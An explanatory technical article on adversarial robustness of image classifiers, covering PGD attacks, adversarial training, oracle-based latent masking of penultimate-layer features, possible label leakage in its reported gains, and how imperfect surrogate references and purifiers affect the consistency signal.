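# Surrogate reference samples for measuring feature consistency in adversarial defence

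## Adversarial inputs, network features and the missing clean sample

A surrogate reference sample is a stand-in for an input as it was before an attacker altered it. A defender builds the stand-in from the altered input alone, runs both through the same neural network and compares their activations. Where the activations differ strongly, the attack is a likely cause. The technique belongs to adversarial robustness, a field of machine learning that deals with inputs altered to make a model fail. Most of the work concerns image classifiers.

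### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it. "Slightly" usually means within a set distance of the original. Let x be the clean sample, the original image written as a list of numbers, and let x̃ be the observed input, which the defender receives. The attacker may choose any x̃ in the ε-ball around x, the set of images whose distance from x is at most ε. Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021), in *Less is More*, write this condition as ‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where p selects the distance measure. Under the most common choice, the ℓ∞ norm, distance is the largest change to any single number in the image.

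The standard test uses ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, frog and truck. Colour intensities run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps. People seldom notice the difference, but it defeats an undefended network. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, includes one such network for comparison, which classifies 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones.

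Projected gradient descent (PGD) is among the most popular ways to find such images. The attack starts from a random point in the ball, computes how the network's loss (its error on the true label) depends on each pixel value, and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the ball, the attack moves the image back to the nearest point inside, and the cycle repeats. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give the update for the perturbation δ as

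δₜ = proj( δₜ₋₁ + α · sign(∇L) )

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and proj is the return to the ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as the many-step version of an older attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. A number after the name gives the count of steps, so PGD-20 takes twenty.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that if the attack misses a harmful perturbation in the ball, the measured figure is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Many researchers therefore report results under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that counts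 an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

### Adversarial training and its gap

Adversarial training is the most successful known way of building a resistant network. For each training image, the trainer runs an attack, often ten steps of PGD, and then updates the network on the attacked image with its original label. The procedure approximates a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in the ball of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

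Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the true label and f_θ for the network. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training against it. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten attack steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Accuracy under attack still falls well short of clean accuracy. When Ozfatura and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, in this way on CIFAR-10, it reached 84.68% clean accuracy but only 47.33% under PGD-20. The attack could therefore cause errors on about 37 more of every 100 test images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard and found a similar gap, with 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The models' clean accuracy was also, on average, 7.59 points below that of ordinary networks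 with the same or a related architecture.

A surrogate reference could close this gap. The network classifies the clean versions of those 37 images correctly, so a defender who could undo the attack's effect inside the network would recover the correct labels without better training data or a larger model.

### Transfer attacks and adaptive attacks

When a defence adds a processing step to a network, the attacker has to choose which system to attack. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on another model, typically the same network without the added step, then applies it to the defended system. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the whole defence. Croce and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights of the classifier and every auxiliary network and knows what the defence optimises at inference. If the defence is randomised,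 only the state of the random number generator is hidden from this attacker.

Transfer attacks take little computation, but a careless one can make a useless defence look good. One of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested added a layer governed by a differential equation after an already robust network. Its designers had reported 57.76% robust accuracy, a gain of about four points, based partly on tests with transferred AutoAttack images. But AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the model it is attacking, and it had mostly failed, so most of the transferred images were clean. Croce and colleagues instead raised the loss on every image as far as they could and transferred the results. Accuracy fell to 52.2%, below the 53.9% of the network without the extra layer. The published figures were too high for all nine defences, and four of the defences weakened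 the network they were supposed to protect.

Adaptive attacks often use two tools, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and expectation over transformation (EOT). BPDA lets an attacker compute gradients through a non-differentiable step by replacing it with a similar differentiable function, often the identity. EOT handles randomness by averaging the model's predictions and gradients over many runs on the same input.

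A defender may make a surrogate reference with a long search or by adding and removing random noise. Such methods rarely appear beside adversarially trained networks in a ranking, because RobustBench excludes randomised models and models that optimise during inference. It does so because a standardised attack can overstate their robustness.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as of 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues trained the leaderboard's top network on 300 million synthetic images. It has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. MeanSparse, an add-on that damps small variations in the network's features, at first seemed to raise this to 75.28%, and Bunzel lists the resulting model as the most robust. Under BPDA, however, its accuracy drops to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the add-on. Outside the leaderboard,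 Wu, Song and colleagues adversarially trained a large vision transformer that reached 74.97% under AutoAttack, as reported in their 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. That is the best figure for a fixed network, one that runs the same computation on every input.

Some results reported in 2026 are higher than 74.97%. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states and measured 76.63% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that uses EOT with 20 samples. Adversarial images computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred to the same network lowered its accuracy to 70.59%. Because this attack did more damage without access to the network than the direct attack did, 76.63% cannot be the worst case, and Habibi and colleagues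 accept that stronger attacks may lower accuracy further. *DIGN* (2026), a noise-based method that adapts an existing robust network, gives 76.11% under AutoAttack, 29.13 points above a conventionally defended network of the same width. Light additions to a network have a poor record of keeping gains of that size under adaptive attack, so 74.97% is the safer yardstick.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Source of figures |
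|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | – | 94.78% | 0.0% | AutoAttack | RobustBench |
| Early PGD-trained WideResNet-34-10 | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | AutoAttack | RobustBench |
| PGD-trained ResNet-18 | 2021 | 84.68% | 47.33% | PGD-20 | Ozfatura and colleagues |
| Best leaderboard entry from 2021 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | AutoAttack and one further attack | RobustBench |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack | RobustBench |
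| Vision transformer ViT-L/2 | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack | Wu and colleagues |

Ozfatura and colleagues' starting figure of 47.33% was therefore low even in 2021, partly because ResNet-18 is small. The best 18-layer network on the leaderboard from that year has 58.50% and was trained with 100 million synthetic images. A defence that raises a small network from 47% into the fifties or sixties may still be a real advance, but the fair comparison is with the same network under the same attack. PGD figures also tend to be slightly higher than AutoAttack figures, by about one point for a 40-step attack according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

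In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people correctly classify only about 90% of the images that AutoAttack produces against the team's best model. In the remaining tenth, the perturbation has changed the image so much that the original label no longer fits, so 100% accuracy is not the natural target either.

### What an attack does to the features

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The last one turns a list of numbers into one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. The list it works on comes from the penultimate layer, and its entries are the features, written z(x). In ResNet-18 there are 512 of them. The score of class c is a weighted sum,

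score_c = w_c1 · z₁ + w_c2 · z₂ + … + b_c

with fixed weights w and a constant b_c. To turn a cat into a frog, an attacker must change the features so that the frog score overtakes the cat score. A change Δzᵢ in one feature moves the frog score relative to the cat score by (w_frog,i − w_cat,i) · Δzᵢ. The attacker can get there by raising features that count for the wrong class, by lowering features that count for the right one, or both.

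Ozfatura and colleagues describe attacks as mostly causing "false activation" at the penultimate layer, meaning high values in features that would be low for the clean image. They connect this with an older explanation of adversarial examples, which holds that some features in the training data predict the label, but a tiny change to the pixels can switch them on or off. A network trained for accuracy uses these fragile features along with the robust ones.

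If an attack damages particular features, a defender can try to regulate them. Earlier methods estimated how important each feature is for a given class and suppressed the unimportant ones. This ties the correction to a predicted class, which the attacker may have changed. A more recent method for regulating activations, from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), raised an adversarially trained ResNet-18's worst-case accuracy across clean inputs and four attacks by 4.99%, with a modest drop in clean accuracy. Ozfatura and colleagues used the amount by which each feature of the particular image has moved, instead of its importance to a class.

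### Oracle, surrogate reference and consistency signal

Measuring that movement takes one subtraction per feature:

sᵢ = | zᵢ(x̃) − zᵢ(x) |

The consistency signal is the absolute difference between a feature's value for the clean image and its value for the observed one. Suppose one feature goes from 0.1 to 2.4 while its neighbour goes from 1.8 to 1.7. The signal is 2.3 for the first feature and 0.1 for its neighbour, so the first is more suspect. A defence can use these per-feature differences to correct a prediction, for example with a latent mask that switches off the features that moved most. It can also add them into a single score and flag the input when the score passes a threshold.

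The formula contains the clean sample x, which the defender does not have. Researchers can still compute the formula in an experiment, because they made the attacked images themselves and kept the originals. They describe this as using an oracle, a hypothetical helper that can see the clean sample but does not exist in deployment.

If the attacker stayed within the perturbation limit ε, the defender knows that the clean sample x lies in the ε-ball around the observed input x̃, because distance is symmetric. This still leaves up to 17³⁰⁷² candidates for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values that may each have moved by any whole number from −8 to +8. The defender therefore uses a surrogate reference, x̂, in place of x, and the signal becomes | zᵢ(x̃) − zᵢ(x̂) |.

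Many methods for constructing x̂ are self-supervised, meaning that the signal that guides training or search comes from the input itself. They use such a signal because the defender doesn't know the true label, which is what the classifier is supposed to find. Without it, a defender can't reverse PGD, which raises the loss on the true label, to lower that loss instead. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy) describes typical self-supervised tasks, such as reconstructing a masked part of an image or giving two views of the same image similar features. A defender can score an input on such a task without knowing what it shows, and then adjust the input until the score improves.

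Learning without labels is not enough to protect features from attack. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Çağatan and colleagues found that attacks reduced the accuracy of the most robust self-supervised model from 74.6% to 40.5% on average, and that of a network trained with labels from 76.1% to 34.5%.

An adaptive attacker can also target the surrogate, because it is a function of x̃. An attacker who knows how the defender computes the surrogate can look for a perturbation that misleads both the classifier and the reference. The oracle does not have this weakness because its reference, the clean sample, is fixed before the attack begins.

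## The consistency signal when the clean sample is known

Before building a surrogate from the observed input, Ozfatura and colleagues tested the consistency signal with the true clean sample as an oracle reference. Robust accuracy rose almost to clean accuracy, but some of the gain may come from information about the correct label, which a defender could not count on having.

### Latent masking with an oracle

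For each attacked image, the oracle computes the consistency signal | zᵢ(x̃) − zᵢ(x) | of every feature, which Ozfatura and colleagues write as σᵢ. The defence receives only a small part of this. The oracle hands over a vector m, which has a 1 for each of the k features that moved most and a 0 for every other feature. The last layer then classifies

(1 − m) ⊗ z(x̃)

where ⊗ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The k least consistent features become zero, and the others keep their observed values. Ozfatura and colleagues call this latent masking. With k = 50, a ResNet-18 keeps 462 of its 512 features.

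The main experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of ε = 8/255 and an attack step size of 2/255. PGD-10 produced the training images and PGD-20 the test images. The trainer has the clean originals, so the network could use oracle masks throughout its 120 training epochs. Latent masking raised robust accuracy from 47.33% with standard adversarial training to 81.63%, while clean accuracy fell only from 84.68% to 83.18%.

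Ozfatura and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less certain of the training labels. They tried it because the mask differs between images of the same class, so a network trained towards full certainty may rely too heavily on whichever features remain. With smoothing γ = 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 91% for the true class and 1% for each of the others. With γ = 0.1 and k = 50, robust accuracy rose to 89.02% and clean accuracy to 89.45%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the best setting raised robust accuracy from 23.87% to 60.55%.

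| Smoothing γ | Features switched off | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | CIFAR-100 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 47.33% | 84.68% | 23.87% | 58.97% |
| 0 | 50 | 81.63% | 83.18% | 49.94% | 66.27% |
| 0 | 75 | 84.70% | 86.06% | 54.80% | 69.90% |
| 0 | 100 | 81.17% | 84.15% | 60.55% | 66.91% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 83.35% | 82.66% | 40.34% | 59.98% |
| 0.05 | 75 | 78.10% | 80.00% | 49.04% | 64.36% |
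| 0.05 | 100 | 83.83% | 84.06% | 48.37% | 60.65% |
| 0.1 | 50 | 89.02% | 89.45% | 46.38% | 65.87% |
| 0.1 | 75 | 88.76% | 86.03% | 59.11% | 69.47% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 86.91% | 86.27% | 41.74% | 58.19% |
| 0.15 | 50 | 83.17% | 80.81% | 46.57% | 65.22% |
| 0.15 | 75 | 82.73% | 83.99% | 55.72% | 68.92% |
| 0.15 | 100 | 87.31% | 86.04% | 56.14% | 66.67% |

Every masked setting has higher accuracy under attack than the unmasked network, by at least 30 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100. Differences among the masked settings are less meaningful. On CIFAR-100 with γ = 0.1, for example, robust accuracy rises from 46.38% to 59.11% and then falls to 41.74% as k increases. The paper reports no repeated runs, so some of this is probably chance variation in training. The 89.02% figure is also the best of twelve results.

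### Why the network has to train with the mask

Ozfatura and colleagues also tried using the mask only in training or only at test time. A network trained with the mask but tested without it reached 44.66% robust and 80.31% clean accuracy, both lower than with standard adversarial training. Applying the oracle's mask to a standard adversarially trained network only at test time barely changed its clean accuracy, at 84.54%, but lowered its robust accuracy from 47.33% to 39.3%.

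Removing the features that moved does not necessarily undo the attack, which helps explain the 39.3%. σ is an absolute difference, so it treats rises and falls alike. If the attack raises a feature from 0.1 to 2.4, setting it to zero brings it close to its clean value. If the attack lowers a feature from 2.0 to 1.2, setting it to zero does further damage, because the remaining 1.2 was still evidence for the right class. Ozfatura and colleagues similarly conclude that an ordinary adversarially trained network finds some of the inconsistent features useful on attacked images. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also argues that non-robust activations may still contain useful cues, and proposes adjusting them instead of switching them off.

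A network that trains with the mask can adapt to the deletions. Ozfatura and colleagues believe that it learns to rely on features that clean and attacked images have in common. It could also learn to use the pattern of deletions as a clue to the class. Both explanations predict the same ablation results, since in both cases the network needs the mask in training and testing.

### Whether the mask gives away the label

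Ozfatura and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. The argument here is an inference from their tables, with support from work on other systems.

A defender who had the clean image could classify it and ignore the attacked one. With the unmasked network, this would give 84.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Five of the twelve masked settings exceed that figure on both attacked and clean images, although one exceeds it on attacked images by only 0.02 points. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy is higher with the mask in eleven of the twelve settings, by up to 10.93 points. Either training with the mask produces a better network, or the mask adds information that the unmasked network could not get from the clean image.

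The true label is one possible source of such information, because PGD uses it to compute the attack. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the loss changes with feature i at the rate

∂L/∂zᵢ = Σ_c p_c · w_ci − w_yi

where p_c is the predicted probability of class c and y is the true class. An attacker gains most by moving features whose weight for the true class is far from the average weight. Which features move therefore depends on y, and the mask is a list of the features that moved most. A choice of 50 positions out of 512 can encode up to about 232 bits, while naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3.

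Suppose the network mistakes a clean photograph of a cat for a frog. PGD uses the label "cat", so it pushes the image further from cat and probably raises the frog features even more. The oracle deletes these features because they moved. The cat score may then be the highest, making the answer correct even though the network could not have reached it from the clean image alone. The same thing can happen in the clean accuracy column, because Ozfatura and colleagues applied each mask to both the attacked image and its clean original. An unattacked input would have σᵢ = 0 for every feature, so there would be no 50 largest values to select.

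The last layer can also learn to use the mask itself to classify. Features in ResNet-18 are never negative, so deleting a feature with a negative weight for "cat" raises the cat score. Training can therefore set the weights so that certain deletions count as evidence for a class.

*ReACT-CLIP* (Malik, Aremu and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak in defences for CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written class descriptions. The defences average the features of several noisy copies of an image, then move the observed features towards that average and past it. When PGD was used to attack every test image, including the third or so that CLIP already got wrong, accuracy under attack reached 85.3%, well above CLIP's clean accuracy of 66.5%. The highest accuracy also came under the strongest attack, although a real defence should not work better as attacks get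 stronger. At its peak, the correction fixed about two thirds of the images that CLIP had originally misclassified.

These extra correct answers came from the attack itself. When Malik and colleagues applied the same correction to the same misclassified images without attacking them first, almost none became correct. The attack had pushed each image away from its true class, and the correction reversed the push and overshot. When Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly, no setting exceeded 66.5%. These defences had to estimate the attack's direction from noisy copies, whereas the oracle computes every feature's movement exactly, so its mask could reveal at least as much.

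The same problem occurs in research on explaining predictions. Feature attribution methods score the parts of an input by their influence on a prediction, and researchers often test these methods by keeping only the highest-scoring parts. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove in *Don't be fooled* that if the method uses the true label, the selected parts can predict that label better than the whole input does. For instance, a patient's full discharge summary might indicate a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, but the chance may appear to be 80% if the method drops the word "denies" from "denies chest pain". Jethani and colleagues also prove that the selected parts cannot predict the label better than the whole input on average when the selection depends on the input alone.

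The oracle's mask depends on the true label through the attack, so it falls under the first result. A mask made with a surrogate reference is computed from the observed input, so it falls under the second. This mask can't add information that the observed input lacks, but it can still help a real network, which doesn't use its input perfectly.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, show how much a mask can reveal by itself. They trained a ResNet-18 on masks that marked the important pixels of CIFAR-10 images, without any of the pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% with full images. They separate the mask's contribution as follows:

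I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one quantity from another, C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the masked image. The first term on the right is the information that the remaining pixel values add, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term offsets the second, but it is zero if one can recover the mask from the masked image, as when every removed pixel has the same recognisable value. Latent masking also uses a single value, zero, so the network may be able to recover the mask in the same way.

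### Other explanations and a test

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives a reason for doubt. It reports that networks trained on single-step attacks could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. The paper calls this "label leaking" and attributes it to the attack's use of the true label, which left a simple pattern that the network could learn. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, and PGD is iterative. But those networks had to find the pattern in the attacked image, whereas the oracle isolates it by subtracting the clean features. Malik and colleagues' leak also appeared under ten-step PGD, so using an iterative attack does not rule out leaking.

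In five of the CIFAR-10 settings, accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, by up to 2.73 points. This is a weaker sign than the high clean accuracy. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same reversal even when the attack does not use true labels, and attributes it to single-step adversarial training. Ozfatura and colleagues trained their networks on attacked images, so the networks may handle the masked features of such images slightly better.

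Label smoothing could account for part of the gain. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) found that smoothing alone can make a network more resistant to PGD, and Ozfatura and colleagues give no result for an unmasked network with smoothing. But in Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, removing smoothing, dropout (randomly switching off features in training) or both changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and accuracy under attack went up. Smoothing also cannot explain the highest clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 69.90%, because that network was trained without it.

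Another possibility is that the mask regularises the network, keeping it from fitting its training images too closely, much as dropout does. If so, some of the benefit should remain when the mask is removed. In the ablation, clean accuracy without the mask was 80.31%, about four points below that of the ordinary network. This counts against regularisation but doesn't rule it out, because the network had never used all 512 features at once. Ozfatura and colleagues also ran the ablation only with k = 50 and no smoothing, a setting in which clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was not unusually high even with the mask.

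Label information seems the most likely reason for the high clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but confirming this would take a new experiment. Kurakin and colleagues recommend computing attacks from the model's predicted label instead of the true one. For latent masking, an unmasked network could predict a label for each clean image, and PGD could use that label in both training and testing. The mask would then contain no information about the class beyond what that network could infer from the clean image. If clean accuracy fell back to the unmasked level, the true label was responsible for the excess. If it stayed high, smoothing or regularisation would be the better explanation, and these could be distinguished by training one network with smoothing and no mask, and another with 50 random features removed per image.

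Swapping masks would test the role of consistency more directly. Each image would receive the mask of another image from the same class, which would preserve any class pattern but remove the information about how the image's own features moved. If accuracy stayed high, the network would be relying mostly on the class pattern.

Without such tests, 84.68% is a safer ceiling for CIFAR-10 than 89.02%. Even the main experiment's 81.63% may be too high for a defence under adaptive attack, because the paper does not say whether PGD took the masking step into account. An attacker who knew about it could spread the change over more than 50 features, or move the true class's features furthest so that the defence deletes them. Later summaries can also omit the method's reliance on an oracle. In *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026) credit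 latent masking with "substantial robustness gains" and describe it as comparing activations before and after an attack, but they do not mention that a deployed defence has no access to the pre-attack activations.

### Suppressing features by class

Methods that suppress features by their importance to a class do not need a clean sample. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined the channels of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. A channel is a grid of activations, and at the penultimate layer its average is one feature. Around 150 of the 512 channels counted against the true class and were still much more active on attacked images than on clean ones.

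Channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS) aims to suppress such channels. A small auxiliary classifier, called a probe, makes a rough prediction from a layer's features. CIFS then computes how strongly each channel affects the combined score of the two most likely classes and converts the result into a multiplier. Channels that lower this score get a multiplier near zero. During training, the true label replaces the probe's top prediction. At test time, only the probe's predictions are available, so the multipliers cannot contain more information about the label than the observed input does.

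CIFS's robust accuracy depends heavily on whether the true class is among the guesses. Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images and among its top two for 71.71%. CIFS reached only 47.24% robust accuracy with the top guess alone, because an attack that made the probe wrong also made the final prediction wrong. With two guesses, it reached 51.23%, against 46.62% for the same network without CIFS. Clean accuracy fell from 84.56% to 83.86%. A 100-step PGD attack reduced robust accuracy to 48.70% with CIFS and 44.72% without it.

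These results come from an adaptive attack, which targets the probes as well as the final prediction. Yan and colleagues tried seven ways of weighting the two targets and reported the lowest accuracy. In this test, an earlier method of the same type, channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS), had 45.29% accuracy under PGD-20, which was worse than using no suppression.

At the last block of a CIFS network, the probe is a single linear layer, so a channel's effect on the top two class scores is the sum of its two weights. Any two images with the same top two predicted classes therefore get the same mask there, even if the attacks changed completely different features, whereas the consistency signal would distinguish them.

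Latent masking scored 81.63%, about 30 points above CIFS's 51.23%, but it was an oracle with access to the clean image, while CIFS used only the observed input. A defence with a surrogate reference also has to work without the clean image.

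## How an imperfect reference changes the signal

Let σ̂ᵢ be the consistency signal that a defence measures with the surrogate reference x̂, and σᵢ the one that the oracle measures with the clean sample x. The gap between them depends on the reference error,

eᵢ = | zᵢ(x̂) − zᵢ(x) |

which is the amount by which the surrogate's feature misses the clean value.

### The error bound and the mask

By the triangle inequality, | σ̂ᵢ − σᵢ | ≤ eᵢ, so if a feature of the surrogate lies within 0.1 of its clean value, the measured signal for that feature lies within 0.1 of the oracle's. The signal shrinks if the surrogate retains part of the attack, because the surrogate is then closer to the observed input, and grows if the surrogate errs in the opposite direction.

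On an unattacked input, x̃ equals x, so the oracle's signal is zero and the defence measures only reference error (σ̂ᵢ = eᵢ). Latent masking would still switch off k features, namely those the surrogate reproduces worst.

A detector that adds the signals into one score can be wrong by as much as the sum of the reference errors. In a ResNet-18 with 512 features, an error of only 0.05 per feature could shift the total by 25.6. A mask depends on the ranking of the features instead. Let η be the largest reference error of any feature, and let σ₍ₖ₎ be the k-th largest oracle signal. The surrogate's mask is the same as the oracle's if

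σ₍ₖ₎ − σ₍ₖ₊₁₎ > 2η

Each of the oracle's top k features has a surrogate signal of at least σ₍ₖ₎ − η, and every other feature has one of at most σ₍ₖ₊₁₎ + η. When the gap exceeds 2η, these ranges cannot overlap, so the masks agree. They may also agree when the gap is smaller, for instance if the errors near the cutoff are small, but this is not guaranteed.

With 512 features the gap is usually tiny. If the signals range from 0 to 2.5, neighbouring values in the ranking differ by about 0.005 on average, so with a typical gap, every feature of the surrogate would have to be within 0.0025 of its clean value. A weaker but more useful guarantee is that the surrogate's mask always includes a feature whose oracle signal is more than 2η above σ₍ₖ₊₁₎, and never one whose signal is more than 2η below σ₍ₖ₎. The surrogate and oracle masks can therefore disagree only in a band around the cutoff.

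The size of η depends on where the surrogate lies. Ozfatura and colleagues call a feature consistent if its value differs by at most a small amount β between any two images in the ε-ball around the clean sample x. A surrogate in that ball therefore has a reference error of at most β on every consistent feature. But the defender can only search around the observed input x̃, and an image within ε of x̃ may be as far as 2ε from x. The definition doesn't bound the error for surrogates outside the ε-ball around x.

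An experiment on CIFAR-10 gives a rough idea of how much an imperfect reference lowers robust accuracy. Ozfatura and colleagues classified the surrogate image itself, without a mask, and measured 56.86% robust accuracy. When an oracle moved each surrogate back into the clean sample's ball, robust accuracy was 79.3%. Some of the difference may arise because moving the surrogate also adds information about the clean sample.

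### An example with six features

Suppose a network has six features and the defence switches off k = 2 of them.

| Feature | Clean | Attacked | Surrogate | Oracle signal | Surrogate signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

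The oracle removes features 2 and 4, which were zero on the clean image and became active under the attack. The surrogate removes features 2 and 5. Its largest error is 0.3, on feature 4, so the guarantee requires a gap of more than 0.6 between the second and third largest oracle signals, but the actual gap is 0.1. Features 1, 3 and 6 are far enough below the cutoff that errors of this size could not have brought them into the mask.

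The surrogate's features are very close to the clean ones by one overall measure, cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and equals 1 when the directions are the same. The similarity to the clean features is 0.995 for the surrogate's features and 0.88 for the attacked ones.

One of the surrogate's two choices is wrong, and the error is serious because it deletes feature 5, the strongest feature of the clean image. After the oracle's mask, the remaining features have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the clean ones. After the surrogate's mask, the similarity is 0.60, below the 0.88 of the attacked features with no mask. Feature 5 is real evidence, but its signal was nearly equal to that of feature 4, a false activation. The defender would do better to classify this surrogate directly.

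Ozfatura and colleagues report similar figures for four test images that the network misclassified under attack but classified correctly from the surrogate. The cosine similarity with the clean features was between 0.80 and 0.91 for the attacked images and between 0.93 and 0.99 for the surrogates. The surrogates were therefore closer to the clean features overall, but they wouldn't necessarily have produced the right masks, since the six-feature surrogate has a similarity at least as high and still fails.

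### What a purifier adds and what it leaves behind

Many defences obtain the surrogate from a purifier P, a function that changes an input before classification so as to remove an attacker's perturbation. The surrogate is then x̂ = P(x̃), and its comparison with the observed input splits into three parts:

z(x̃) − z(P(x̃)) = a − b − c

- a = z(x̃) − z(x) is the attack's effect on the features, and its absolute values are the oracle signal.
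- b = z(P(x)) − z(x) is the shift that P would cause on the clean sample.
- c = z(P(x̃)) − z(P(x)) is the part of the attack that survives P.

If P uses random numbers, b and c must use the same ones. The reference error is the absolute value of b + c. For feature 2 in the example, a is 1.4 and the surrogate's value is 0.2. If P would have raised the clean value from 0 to 0.1, then b and c are both 0.1 and the signal is 1.2. Without an attack, the signal would have been 0.1.

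A purifier that returns its input unchanged has b = 0 and c = a, so the signal is zero however strong the attack. At the other extreme, a purifier that always returns the same grey square removes every attack, so c = 0. But the signal is then the distance between the input's features and those of the grey square, which is large for both attacked and unattacked images.

Useful purifiers lie between these extremes. If a fraction ρ of the attack's effect on a feature survives, the signal is | (1 − ρ)a − b | under attack and | b | without one. In general, the signal under attack is at least | a | − | b | − | c |, so an attack is certain to raise it if

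| a | > 2| b | + | c |

The shift b can both hide the signal on an attacked input and create one on an unattacked input. Making a purifier stronger, for example by blurring over a wider area, tends to reduce c but increase b.

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, use a similar split for the purified image itself. They call P(x) the anchor point, and approximate the purified attack as

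P(x + δ) ≈ P(x) + J · δ

where δ is the perturbation and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of P's derivatives at x. The compression rate is the size of P(x + δ) − P(x) divided by the size of δ, so a rate of 0.2 means that a fifth of the perturbation remains. Liu and Wei conclude that a good purifier needs strong compression and high accuracy at the anchor points.

A defence that only classifies the purified image can tolerate an anchor point that differs from the clean image, as long as the class stays the same. If the defence compares features, however, any shift in the anchor's features enters the signal. The shift can be substantial. The diffusion purifiers that Liu and Wei tested left attacked images further from the clean originals, in pixel distance, than they were before purification.

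A defender can measure b in advance on stored clean images and c on attacks made for the purpose, but cannot measure either for the input at hand, because both contain x.

### Estimating the distance to an unseen clean signal

Research on image denoising has found ways to estimate the distance to a clean image that nobody has seen. They apply to random noise. Let y = x + n be a noisy image with K pixel values, where n is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance τ², drawn independently for each pixel. Let h be a denoiser. Soltanayev and Chun (2018), in *Training and Refining Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data*, give Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE) as

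SURE = (1/K) ‖y − h(y)‖² − τ² + (2τ²/K) Σᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂yᵢ

Every term in SURE depends only on the noisy image, the denoiser and the noise variance. Yet its average over draws of the noise equals the average of the true squared error per pixel, (1/K) ‖x − h(y)‖².

To see why, expand the distance that can be measured:

‖h(y) − y‖² = ‖h(y) − x‖² − 2⟨h(y) − x, n⟩ + ‖n‖²

The angle brackets stand for the sum of pixel-by-pixel products. The last term averages to Kτ², which is known. The middle term reflects how much of the noise the denoiser has copied into its output, and seems to require the clean image. Stein's lemma shows that for Gaussian noise its average depends only on how strongly each output pixel responds to the same pixel of the input:

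E⟨h(y), n⟩ = τ² E Σᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂yᵢ

SURE handles both extreme purifiers correctly. If h returns its input, the measured distance is zero and every derivative is 1, so the estimate is −τ² + 2τ² = τ², which is the noise that remains. If h returns a fixed grey square, the derivatives are zero, and the estimate is the measured distance minus the noise variance.

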